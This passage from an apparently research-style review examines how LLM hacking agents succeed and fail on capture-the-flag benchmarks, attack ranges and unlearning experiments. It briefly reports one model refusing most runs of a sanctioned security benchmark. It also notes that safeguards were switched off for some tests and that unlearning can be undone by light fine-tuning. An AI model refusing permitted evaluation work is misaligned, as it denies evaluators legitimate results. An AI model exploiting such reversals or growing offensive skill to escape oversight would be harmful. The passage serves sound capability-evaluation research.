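The documents in that experiment stayed the same throughout an attack. Ji and colleagues built an agent, CTFAgent, that instead looks up knowledge as it needs it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The knowledge comes from what they had extracted for CTFKnow. When the agent reads a piece of code, the system searches for similar vulnerable code and adds the two closest pieces of knowledge as hints. When the agent proposes a way to exploit the flaw, the system searches again for advice on that method.

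CTFAgent also has better tools than competing agents. It can hold a live conversation with a remote server, it uses a better program for turning compiled software back into readable code, and it gets hints about common mistakes with tools.

CTFAgent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 73 of the 100 challenges in InterCode-CTF, while the original InterCode agent solved 39. This comparison overstates the value of retrieval because the agents' tools also differed. CTFAgent solved 59 challenges without retrieval, and 61 with retrieval but only basic tools. Retrieved knowledge therefore helped an agent that already had good tools solve 14 more challenges.

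Retrieval led to 14 more solutions: six in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), five in cryptography, three in forensics and none in the other categories.

Ji and colleagues also recorded whether the agent had identified the right vulnerability, even if it failed to capture the flag. It did so in 82 challenges with retrieval and 76 without, a gain of six, while the number of complete solutions rose by 14. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped mostly after the diagnosis, when the agent needed to know how people usually exploit that kind of flaw. This fits the CTFKnow results, where models did well at recognising an answer but less well at producing one that works.

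Retrieval helped less on the NYU CTF dataset, a harder set of 200 challenges. With both retrieval and better tools, CTFAgent solved 18 (9%). It solved 13 without retrieval, and eight with retrieval but only basic tools. An earlier agent with neither retrieval nor the better tools had also solved about eight, so a library of nearly 2,000 pieces of relevant knowledge made no measurable difference until the agent had better tools.

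Retrieval can also do harm. Ji and colleagues saw cases in which the system retrieved knowledge that did not fit the scenario and misled the agent, so an agent that depends on a library still has to judge whether the advice applies.

In any experiment with published write-ups, the library may also contain the solution to a test challenge or to a close copy of it. The agent would then be looking up the answer, and the gain wouldn't show whether general knowledge helps. CTFAgent's result in a real competition, picoCTF 2024, is somewhat reassuring. It solved 19 challenges and placed in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 participants, while an earlier agent would have placed in the top 47.2%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval either, since CTFAgent also had better tools.

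Ji and colleagues then kept the same library and tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the 27 InterCode challenges that GPT-4 Turbo had failed. It solved 11. This counts against the strong form of the thesis, since changing the model added nearly as many solved challenges as retrieval had.

Several things weaken the result. GPT-4 Turbo had only one try at each challenge and might have solved a few of the 27 with a second. The reasoning model may also have known more to begin with. The combined total of 84 assumes that o1-preview would have solved all 73 earlier successes, which Ji and colleagues did not test because of the cost. They also never ran o1-preview without the library, so it is unknown whether a reasoning model still needed it.

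### Models that no longer need the notes

Another experiment suggests that by early 2025 the better models could do without such help, at least on common targets. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, built an agent that used OpenAI's o1 to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plan. They tested it on a simulated company network that ran Microsoft's Active Directory on five servers and had many insecure settings. The agent took over user accounts without human help.

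Happe and Cito considered supplying background knowledge on penetration testing, but left it out after preliminary tests convinced them that OpenAI's models had already learned enough of it in training. They report this finding in one sentence of their method description, without figures or a comparison between agents with and without the extra knowledge. In their later review, they present it more firmly, as a result of the study.

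The agent's instructions also gave it knowledge beyond what it had learned in training. They named two standard models of how attacks proceed, listed likely user names, and included corrections about tools. For example, one popular program had changed its name when new maintainers took over, and the older version, which was still installed, was unstable. The instructions told the agent to use the new version and sketched how. This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a model may have learned an old version of it in training.

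This may explain why added knowledge seems useless in one study and valuable in another. Deng and colleagues' agent did better once it had documentation for its tools. Both that agent and Happe and Cito's may have known enough about attacks but still needed current details about their tools. Malformed commands and missing software are separate issues, but at least some of those failures come from a lack of facts.

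The choice of target also matters, because Active Directory is one of the best-documented subjects in offensive security and the simulated network that Happe and Cito used is public, with published walkthroughs. They searched the agent's records for signs that it had memorised the answers, such as using a password before discovering it, and found none. That rules out the crudest form of contamination, but a model could still have learned from the walkthroughs which attacks to try first. Background knowledge would probably have been more useful on a less familiar system.

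By 2026, models could write exploits with much less help than GPT-4 may have had in 2024. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on recent security patches, from which an attacker can infer the repaired flaw. It produced eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. From 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, it produced eight complete exploits that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The agents in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* had no public exploit to copy and developed their own by reading source code, debugging, and trial and error.

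The *ExploitGym* benchmark tests whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of its test cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. The main experiments were run with the developers' safeguards switched off.

These results undercut Rohlf's broader scepticism about what models could do, though not his criticism of the 2024 experiment. They are weaker evidence about what caused the improvement, because nobody varied the models' knowledge in these tests. Stronger reasoning may have helped the models use what they knew, and also reduced how much they needed to know, since a model that can derive a missing detail from source code doesn't have to remember it.

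### Taking knowledge out of a model

In all the experiments so far, the researchers changed what an agent could read and left its training alone. The reverse experiment removes knowledge from the model itself. Developers can do this through unlearning, which is further training that tries to erase a subject from a finished model, or through data filtering, which keeps the subject out of the training text.

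Li, Pan and colleagues published an unlearning method together with the WMDP questions. The method retrains a model so that text on dangerous subjects produces scrambled internal signals, while text on other subjects produces nearly the same signals as before. When they applied it to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its score on WMDP-cyber fell from 44% to about 28%, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell by about one point.

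Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model had lost nearly all of its measurable knowledge. It had little to begin with, since a score of 44%, corrected for guessing, corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers.

That makes the result hard to extend to practical attacks. Fang and colleagues built agents from two other models of the same size and family, and neither exploited any of the 15 flaws, even with the descriptions. A model like this has almost no practical attack ability for unlearning to remove. To learn whether unlearning weakens an attacker, researchers would have to run the same attacks before and after applying it to a model that can already break into systems.

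A low quiz score after unlearning doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of the dangerous abilities that an unlearning method had seemed to remove. The method had apparently blocked access to the knowledge but left much of it in place.

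Filtering the training data is more thorough because the model never sees the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training text, then trained models from scratch on what remained. The models did badly on questions about the removed material, kept their other abilities and resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

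This last finding matters more for hacking than for biology, because a hacking agent can usually search the web and most security knowledge is online. An attacker could restore the filtered facts by letting the agent look them up, much as CTFAgent does with its library. Filtering would then hinder an agent with a good search tool much less than one that works offline or doesn't know what to search for.

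Deciding what to filter is also harder. A description of how a program can write past the end of its memory helps attackers exploit the mistake and programmers avoid it. Server manuals, bug reports and the source code of security tools are also useful to both groups. If a developer removed all this material, the model would probably get worse at ordinary programming, so a drop in its hacking ability could not be attributed to the loss of security facts alone. If the developer removed only published exploits, the model could reconstruct many of them from its remaining general knowledge.

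It is therefore still unknown whether removing security facts would lower practical performance or only quiz scores. The experiments with supplied knowledge suggest that this depends on the fact. GPT-4 failed when it lacked one specific detail of the container flaw and could not look it up. When Zhu and colleagues removed documents about general techniques, their agents could still exploit most of the flaws they had exploited before, but needed more attempts.

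A clearer answer would come from training two versions of a capable model, one with security text and one without, and testing each with and without access to a library of the missing material. If the filtered model matched the other once it had the library, the lost facts would account for the difference. If it still did worse with every relevant document available, training on security text must teach something that looking up facts can't replace, such as a sense of which fact to look for.

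## Tool syntax and execution

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, looking things up helped the agent mostly after it had identified a flaw and had to turn it into a working attack. Execution depends partly on knowledge, because a model may not have learned the correct syntax for a command. But an agent with the necessary knowledge can still send the right command to the wrong machine or never try the right attack.

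### From intention to command

Once an agent has set a goal, it has to choose a tool, write an instruction in the exact form the tool accepts, read the output and correct any errors. It can fail at any of these steps.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that chose the wrong tool. The agent found a network's web servers in nine commands. It should then have checked them for weaknesses, but it launched three unrelated exploits and gave up. In other cases, the agent cannot use the right tool. Ji and colleagues attribute some of their agent's failures to its environment, which did not support security programs that need more than text to operate.

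One wrong character can also make an otherwise correct instruction fail. *Watching Agents Work* (Koyalwar, 2026) describes a model that worked out an entire attack on a website but failed because it put an unencoded ampersand in a web form. Ampersands separate form fields, so an unencoded one splits the input in two.

Tool output gets harder to read as it accumulates. Singer and colleagues describe an attack in which a single command returned over 30,000 characters, mostly file paths. By the end, the agent had run 108 commands and its transcript had reached 54,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that transcripts this long make models lose track of the plan.

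An agent fails to correct a mistake when it doesn't notice what went wrong. Another model that Koyalwar observed read the right server name in a configuration file, then sent its requests to a different server 24 times in a row. A malformed command often produces an error message that explains the mistake, but a well-formed command sent to the wrong server may produce nothing that points to the cause.

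### Incalmo

Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo so that a model could attack a network without writing the commands itself. The model chooses among five broad tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher permissions, searching a machine for useful information and copying data out. Programs that contain no language model then carry out each task using known exploits and standard techniques. Incalmo also records what the attacker has found and which machines it controls, and works out possible routes through the network. The model can query both instead of searching a long transcript.

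The tests of Incalmo used 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to steal data in ten networks and to take full control of important machines in the other 30. Some networks followed published accounts of real attacks, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. All were vulnerable through known flaws and careless configuration, and none had active defenders.

For comparison, the team gave Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt they had written with a specialist at an AI company. Each system had five tries at each network, and each try could last up to 75 minutes. A system succeeded on a network if it captured at least one important target in any try.

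| Set-up | Networks tested | Networks successfully attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 writing its own commands | 40 | 3 |
| Incalmo with Sonnet 4 | 40 | 37 |
| Incalmo with each of ten models | 10 | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Incalmo with 19 small actions in place of the five broad tasks, with each of ten models | 10 | 0 |
| Incalmo with Sonnet 3.5 also carrying out every task | 3 | 0 |

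With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five tries on 28 of the 40 networks, but it captured every important target on only nine. An earlier version of Incalmo had made a similar difference for older models. According to Anthropic, those models fully compromised five of ten networks with Incalmo and partly compromised four more. Without it, the only success was one model stealing a single file.

### What the layer contributed

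Models seem able to plan an attack but unable to write the commands for it. On nine of ten networks, small models using Incalmo did better than large models writing their own commands. If planning had been the main difficulty, the large models should still have done better.

But the results for the 19 small actions don't fit this reading. The actions were ready-made, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular known flaw, so the model had hardly any syntax to get wrong. It could also still query Incalmo's records and its map of possible routes. Yet no model succeeded on any of the ten networks, although Sonnet 4 with a plain command line had succeeded on two of them. Removing the burden of syntax was evidently not enough, and the models also needed someone to combine the small actions into larger routines.

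Singer and colleagues' analysis of the failed attacks also suggests that wrong commands were only part of the problem. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the tasks the comparison agent attempted were irrelevant to a successful attack. Wrong commands accounted for 6% to 41%, which the paper describes once as a share of the relevant tasks and once as a share of all tasks.

Incalmo prevents many of these bad choices by making some of the decisions itself. When the model issues a command to move to a certain machine, a program looks up which routes are possible and which known exploit fits. When the model issues a command to copy data out, a program finds the path. Experienced intruders make such decisions by routine, and Incalmo encodes those routines in software. It therefore adds knowledge of procedures, which Ji and colleagues' quiz hardly tests.

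A stock of techniques is not enough without a planner either. The team also tried Caldera, a conventional attack program with over 1,000 actions and no language model. It failed on the ten networks and frequently attacked the machine it was running on. Incalmo's language model chose the next step in an unfamiliar network, and even a small model did this well enough for most of these networks. That supports the weak form of the thesis, at least for undefended networks with known flaws. Anthropic cautions that the designers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, so the same layer would do worse on a real network.

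Sonnet 3.5 failed when it carried out every task itself, but it succeeded on all three networks when it handled only the moves between machines and conventional programs did the rest. Modest unreliability in each task may explain the difference. If a model completes each kind of task 60% of the time and an attack needs all five kinds, it will complete the attack 60% of the time when it handles only one kind, but 8% of the time when it handles all five. The real odds were probably different because agents can retry, although the team allowed only ten exchanges per task to limit the cost.

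A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has since done part of this work without the layer. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the model stole all the personal data in the Equifax simulation using only standard tools. It recognised the published flaw immediately and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. Singer and colleagues had found that Sonnet 4 tried to write an exploit for the same flaw but got it wrong. The exploit had been public for years before either model existed, so both could have learned it, and Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reproduced it more accurately. However, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five tries on that network, and that it made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks without the toolkit.

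### The right flaw and an unfinished attack

Koyalwar, of the security company ProjectDiscovery, investigated why agents stop where they do. He told models to break into websites without giving them source code or hints. He discarded six broken targets from a set of 60, leaving 54. He tested Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4).

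Most of the successes began with recognition. The models had no method to follow, and they usually guessed the exact type of flaw at a given address without first surveying the whole site. The guesses were nearly always right, and they were cheaper and faster than systematic exploration. The knowledge explanation predicts roughly this for familiar kinds of target.

Koyalwar then read the raw logs of the failures by hand. Of 54 cases, only one was a genuine failure to discover the flaw, while in 46 the model attacked the right flaw but could not finish. The account doesn't make clear whether the 54 are failed runs or the 54 targets, but in either case the model had found the right flaw in most of them. He concludes that the bottleneck is turning knowledge into action, and says he could hardly find a model that simply lacked the knowledge.

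His examples include more kinds of failure than that conclusion suggests. The ampersand was a syntax error, but the model that kept contacting the wrong server had lost or ignored something it had read. In a third run, the model named both the catalogued flaw and the right technique three times over forty turns but did something else each time, so its syntax was never tested. Better recall of commands would have helped only in the first case.

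Some of the 46 may also involve missing facts. A model can attack the right flaw with the right general method and still lack one detail about that version of the software, as GPT-4 did with the container flaw that Rohlf tested. Koyalwar's labels show that the model knew about the flaw, but not that it knew everything the exploit required.

### Tools, tips and the NYU challenges

Researchers can also change an agent's environment and measure how much its results improve. The 2026 paper *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compares ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, the harder of the two sets that Ji and colleagues used. The agents ran either on Ubuntu, a general-purpose operating system, or on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work that came with more than 100 hacking tools installed.

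Agents on Kali solved 9.5 percentage points more of the 200 challenges, equivalent to 19 challenges. Tips for each category of challenge and automatically generated prompts often lowered the success rate when the agent was already well equipped. If the models had lacked general knowledge about the categories, the tips should have helped. The advice may have been poor, or may have steered the agents away from better ideas of their own.

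The agents used a scaffold called D-CIPHER, in which one model plans and hands tasks to others that carry them out. Pairing a stronger model in one role with a weaker one in the other brought no meaningful benefit, and teams that used the same model in both roles did better. Incalmo gained a lot by separating planning from execution, but it gave the execution to conventional programs that nearly always performed the routine correctly. A weaker model in that role can misunderstand the plan as well as get the command wrong.

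The choice of model mattered more than the tools. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of the challenges and Gemini 3 Pro 52%. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that D-CIPHER originally solved 19% of the same benchmark. Even if better tools account for 9.5 of the 40 points gained since then, newer models are the most likely source of most of the remaining 30 or so. Some of that gain could come from contamination, since the challenges and many of their solutions are public.

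### Why two studies disagree about knowledge

Koyalwar found almost no failures of knowledge, but a year earlier *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) had identified knowledge gaps as the most common cause of failure. The study tested seven models on 50 challenges selected from NYU CTF Bench, also using D-CIPHER. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the record of each failed run and assigned one or more causes from a list of 21. It chose "Knowledge or Domain Expertise Gap" most often, followed by failure to develop an exploit and insufficient reconnaissance.

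The three weakest of the seven models account for 121 of the 207 failures, or 58%. Qwen 3 solved 14 of the 50 challenges, DeepSeek V3 solved 11 and Llama 4 Maverick solved four, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38. The ranking of causes therefore describes the failures of weak models from early 2025 more than those of strong ones.

Models have also improved a great deal on these challenges. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, ran six newer models on the same 50 challenges with the same scaffold. The median model recovered the flag in 86% of its runs, compared with 40% for the seven earlier models. The newer figure is inflated by flags that the agent came across or worked out without a visible exploit, but it is still roughly three-quarters when only flags backed by an observed attack are counted. Many of the knowledge gaps of 2025 would presumably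 not appear if Shao and colleagues repeated their analysis with current models.

The tasks differ as well. All of Koyalwar's targets were websites, where the same few types of flaw recur and a model can often recognise one from how a page behaves. Only three of Shao and colleagues' 50 challenges were about the web. Sixteen required the agent to analyse a compiled program and twelve to break a cipher, which may depend on a mathematical result that few people have written about. Missing knowledge is more likely to be the obstacle in such challenges.

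Part of the disagreement may also come from how the failures were labeled. The judging model had an expert's solution to each challenge, so an agent that never used the expert's trick could look ignorant of it, even if it could have explained the trick correctly when asked. The judging model could also assign several causes to one failure, so the most common cause may not be the decisive one. Koyalwar read the runs alone and checked instead whether the agent had attacked the right flaw. The judging model could therefore label a run as a knowledge gap when Koyalwar would count it as a failure of execution.

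Classifying failures by fixed rules is less subjective but reveals less about their causes. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a program sorted failures partly by whether the agent had run out of room in its transcript, used up its allowed rounds or submitted a wrong flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) had used similar categories and found that GPT-3.5 gave up in 47% of its failures. An agent may give up because it doesn't know what to try or because everything it tried was malformed, and this category doesn't distinguish between the two.

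Shao and colleagues' scores suggest that the weakness is in execution. Besides naming causes, the judge rated each run on six aspects of skill. Ratings for understanding the vulnerability and for reconnaissance hardly differed between successful and failed runs, but ratings for exploitation, efficiency and adaptability were much lower in the failed ones. The study therefore contains evidence for both diagnoses, and the execution diagnosis fits Koyalwar's findings well.

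On balance, a lack of general security knowledge limited weaker models in 2025 and probably still does in specialised subjects. It rarely stops the strong models of 2026 on ordinary websites. Researchers could test this more firmly by asking the same model, in a separate conversation after each failure, about the fact it seemed to lack. A correct answer would show that the fact was available and the agent failed to use it.

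Newer agents may also need less knowledge of specialised commands. Milner and colleagues found that, outside web challenges, the exploitation stage consisted mostly of writing and running a short program, regardless of model or benchmark. An agent that writes its own program relies on general programming skill, which developers have worked hard to improve, and needs to remember fewer command options for obscure tools.

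### The elicitation gap

A model that fails an attack in one set-up might succeed in another. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with a better scaffold, better settings or more attempts. Koyalwar therefore treats his success rates as minimum figures.

A small change in settings can have a large effect on a model's score, so testing only one setting can understate its capability. Shao and colleagues varied only the maximum length of GPT-4.1's answers. The model solved 20 of the 50 challenges with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but only 10 with a limit of 8,192. They suspect that longer answers distracted the model. Chance may also explain part of the difference.

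An agent that fails because it lacks a tool can appear to lack skill. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), agents failed some web challenges because their environment could not display pages as a browser does or carry out several actions at once. They also consistently overlooked flaws in an application's workflow, such as a step users can skip, because they were searching for common technical mistakes. A purpose-built hacking agent and the general coding agent Claude Code succeeded and failed on the same categories, so a different scaffold did not help with those flaws.

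Limits outside the scaffold also hide capability. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $3. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models because the company's safeguards blocked the attacks, and Koyalwar had the same problem with Claude Mythos and Fable. As a result, public evidence is most limited for some of the most capable models.

It is harder to say whether Incalmo reveals an ability the model already had or supplies a new one. Installing a tool that any attacker could download only removes an obstacle. A program that selects and launches the exploit does part of the work, so the people who wrote it deserve part of the credit for its success. This distinction matters for the thesis about knowledge and reasoning, which concerns what is in the model, but it matters less to a defender, who faces the model and its tools together.

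If stronger models can make up for a poor scaffold, scaffolds should matter less over time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of general assistant tasks, starts from that hypothesis, and Sonnet 4.5's partial success without Incalmo is consistent with it. But scaffolds may still matter on harder targets, since Sonnet 4.5 could not handle five of the networks without Incalmo.

Success rates can be too high as well as too low. Milner and colleagues checked whether the record of each run contained an exploit before the flag appeared, and found one for only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Some of the remaining flags were legitimate because the agent had worked out the answer by reasoning alone, but in other runs the challenge had left the flag exposed. Koyalwar found six targets where the flag could be obtained without an exploit, in one case by making an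 ordinary purchase. His figures are therefore minimums for finding flags, but not necessarily for breaking into websites.

He cannot yet tell how many of his failures reflect a lack of ability and how many a poor set-up. Two ways of measuring this gave answers that differed by a factor of about five. One way to find out would be to repeat the 46 unfinished attacks many times with the same models and better tools, but no new information about the flaws. Attacks that then succeeded would count towards the elicitation gap, the failures caused by poor set-up. For attacks that still failed, the next step would be to supply the missing details one at a time and see whether any of them was enough.

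## Longer reasoning and longer attack chains

An agent that finds the right flaw but can't finish the attack may need better tools, a missing detail, or longer reasoning. Researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing what a model knows, because some models let users turn chain of thought on or off.

### Thinking switched on and off

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested three such models in both modes. Each model worked on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges from four CTF competitions, and took four quizzes on security and IT operations. The agents had one attempt at each Cybench challenge, with a Kali Linux machine, an internet connection and a limit of 30 messages.

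| Model | Challenges solved, thinking off | Challenges solved, thinking on | Average quiz score, thinking off | Average quiz score, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 7 | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 2 | 79.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 9 | 85.3% | 86.6% |

Turning on thinking mode more than tripled the number of challenges that Qwen3 32B solved but hardly changed its quiz scores. The model apparently had the necessary facts in both modes and used them better when it could reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only one more challenge with thinking mode on. The scaffold asked every agent to reason briefly before each command even with thinking mode off, and Claude may have needed the additional reasoning less than Qwen did.

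Forty challenges with one run each is a small sample. If the seven that Qwen3 32B solved with thinking included the two it had solved without, five results changed, all in the same direction. If thinking had no effect, five changes would all go in the same direction about once in 16 times. Claude's single extra challenge could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also can't show which skills improved with thinking. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3 32B's score on a set of recent programming problems from 64% to 91%, so the model may have solved more challenges because it wrote better programs, without planning any better. On GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks that take several steps, its score fell from 34% to 26%. Long attack chains also played little part in the hacking test. Nearly all the challenges that any model solved had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less.

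In the same tests, a quiz revealed little about how well models of that period could solve hacking challenges. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 32B without thinking and two large Llama 3.1 models all scored 88.8% on CyberMetric, a quiz of 10,000 security questions, but Gemini solved eight of the challenges, Qwen two and the Llama models one each. The difference came from something the quiz doesn't measure, though not necessarily reasoning, because these models differ in many other ways.

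### What extra tokens buy

Researchers can also vary how much an agent reasons by limiting its spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this with 39 Cybench challenges. Each model had three runs at every challenge and was not told about the spending limit. The researchers then worked out how each model would have done on a smaller budget by discarding every success that cost more than that budget.

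DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of the challenges within $0.80 per run and 86% within $2.10. The extra ten points came from letting the same runs continue, not from additional knowledge gained in training. GPT-5.5 solved 94%, and most of its successes cost less than $0.80. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 9% because it refused all the other runs, which the researchers counted as failures.

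More tokens can help in several ways, however. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes one long attempt, in which an agent can explore and correct its mistakes, from several short attempts, any of which might succeed. In a long attempt, the agent uses some tokens to think and others to carry out steps. Extra attempts raise the chance of success even if the agent's reasoning doesn't improve.

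One of AISI's findings suggests that repetition does not fully explain why agents use more tokens on long tasks. For each of 78 hacking tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, across 11 models, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Even in these runs, token use grew roughly in line with human time. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions, though individual tasks vary widely around this trend. If agents used more tokens only because they kept starting again, some lucky runs on long tasks should have been short. AISI concludes that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, which may fall as models improve.

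Models have only recently become able to use large token budgets effectively. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, older models soon stopped improving as their budgets grew. They lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Models released in November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

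An agent can also plateau because it lacks a necessary fact that it can neither look up nor work out, however long it runs. AISI could not say exactly how much of the newer models' gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which condensed the history of each run so that the agent could keep track of more of it.

The returns from a larger budget also diminish quickly. On AISI's tasks, each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds a little over five points, so the next five points would take a total of 100 million tokens and the five after that a total of 200 million.

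Some security work hardly benefits from extra computation. *Beyond Success Rate* also had models investigate recorded break-ins by searching a company's logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers attribute good results on this task to disciplined tool use. AISI found a similar plateau on a medical benchmark and suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit. An agent searching logs usually has no comparable way to check its conclusions.

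### The arithmetic of long chains

A long attack can fail at many points. If an attack has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ends the attack, the attack succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will complete a 32-step chain 19% of the time, while one that gets 98% right will complete it about 52% of the time. The second agent is nearly three times as likely to finish the attack, but the difference between the two would be hard to notice in tests of single steps.

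Retries help even more. If the 95% agent can try each step twice, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. It then completes the chain about 92% of the time (0.9975^32).

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that success at one step doesn't affect the next, and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Real agents break all of these assumptions, and the one about retries matters most. An agent that makes a typing mistake will probably get the command right the second time, but one that believes something false will keep failing until it gives up the belief. Koyalwar observed one model send its requests to the wrong server 24 times in a row. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, agents could submit three answers to each challenge, but 83 of the 90 successes came with the first answer.

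Suppose slips cause a fifth of the 95% agent's failures and false beliefs cause the rest. One retry per step then raises its chance of completing 32 steps from 19% to about 27%, far short of 92%. Most of the benefit of retrying depends on whether the agent can reason well enough to revise its beliefs after a failure.

Steps also affect one another. An early mistake can lock an account that the agent needs later, while a stolen administrator's password can make several later steps easy or unnecessary. The formula is therefore a poor way to forecast any particular attack, but it explains why a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap on a long chain, even if the model has learned no new technique.

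### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack chain across about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI normally stops a run at 100 million tokens, and no model completed the range with a budget of less than 30 million.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart added the Chinese model Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

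| Model | Complete solutions in ten runs | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| Most capable US models in mid-2026 | 6 to 7 | 28.5 |

The GPT-5.5 figure is AISI's later one. The first published result was two solutions in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

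Ten runs are too few to rank models that perform similarly. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore differ less than their scores in the table. The rise from no solutions to six or seven within months is much less likely to be due to chance.

If all 32 steps were equally reliable, completing the attack in three of ten attempts would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and completing it in six of ten would require 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

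The steps probably vary widely in difficulty, though. If they were equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps should complete the range in about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the range. That could happen by chance about one time in 12, but it would also be expected if the early steps were easy and a few later ones were hard.

Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to The Decoder, but it was harder for models. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview failed, and the newer version succeeded in three of ten runs. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

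Both models got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, before they reached the control system, so their failures don't show whether they knew enough about industrial equipment to attack it.

It is also unclear why the newer version of Mythos Preview did better. This version is a later checkpoint, a saved state of a model still in training. AISI cites it as evidence that capability can jump without a new release. The additional training may have taught the model new facts, made it more reliable at each step, or both.

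Neither range has defenders or penalties for raising an alarm, so an agent can retry as often as its budget allows, which makes a great difference over 32 steps. The designers of The Last Ones also built in a route to the goal, so an agent that keeps looking has something to find. AISI concludes only that the successful models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they are inside. The Last Ones is also no longer a test for the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved a harder range, which had no planted route, in every completed run.

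### Time horizons

AISI tracks progress over longer periods with a suite of self-contained tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering or attacking websites. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the time for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

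In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. That figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus put the horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, but for a 50% success rate, which is lower than the rate AISI requires.

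AISI's test suite then proved too easy for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time after AISI removed the token limit. Without tasks hard enough to make a model fail, such results show that its time horizon is long but can't measure its length.

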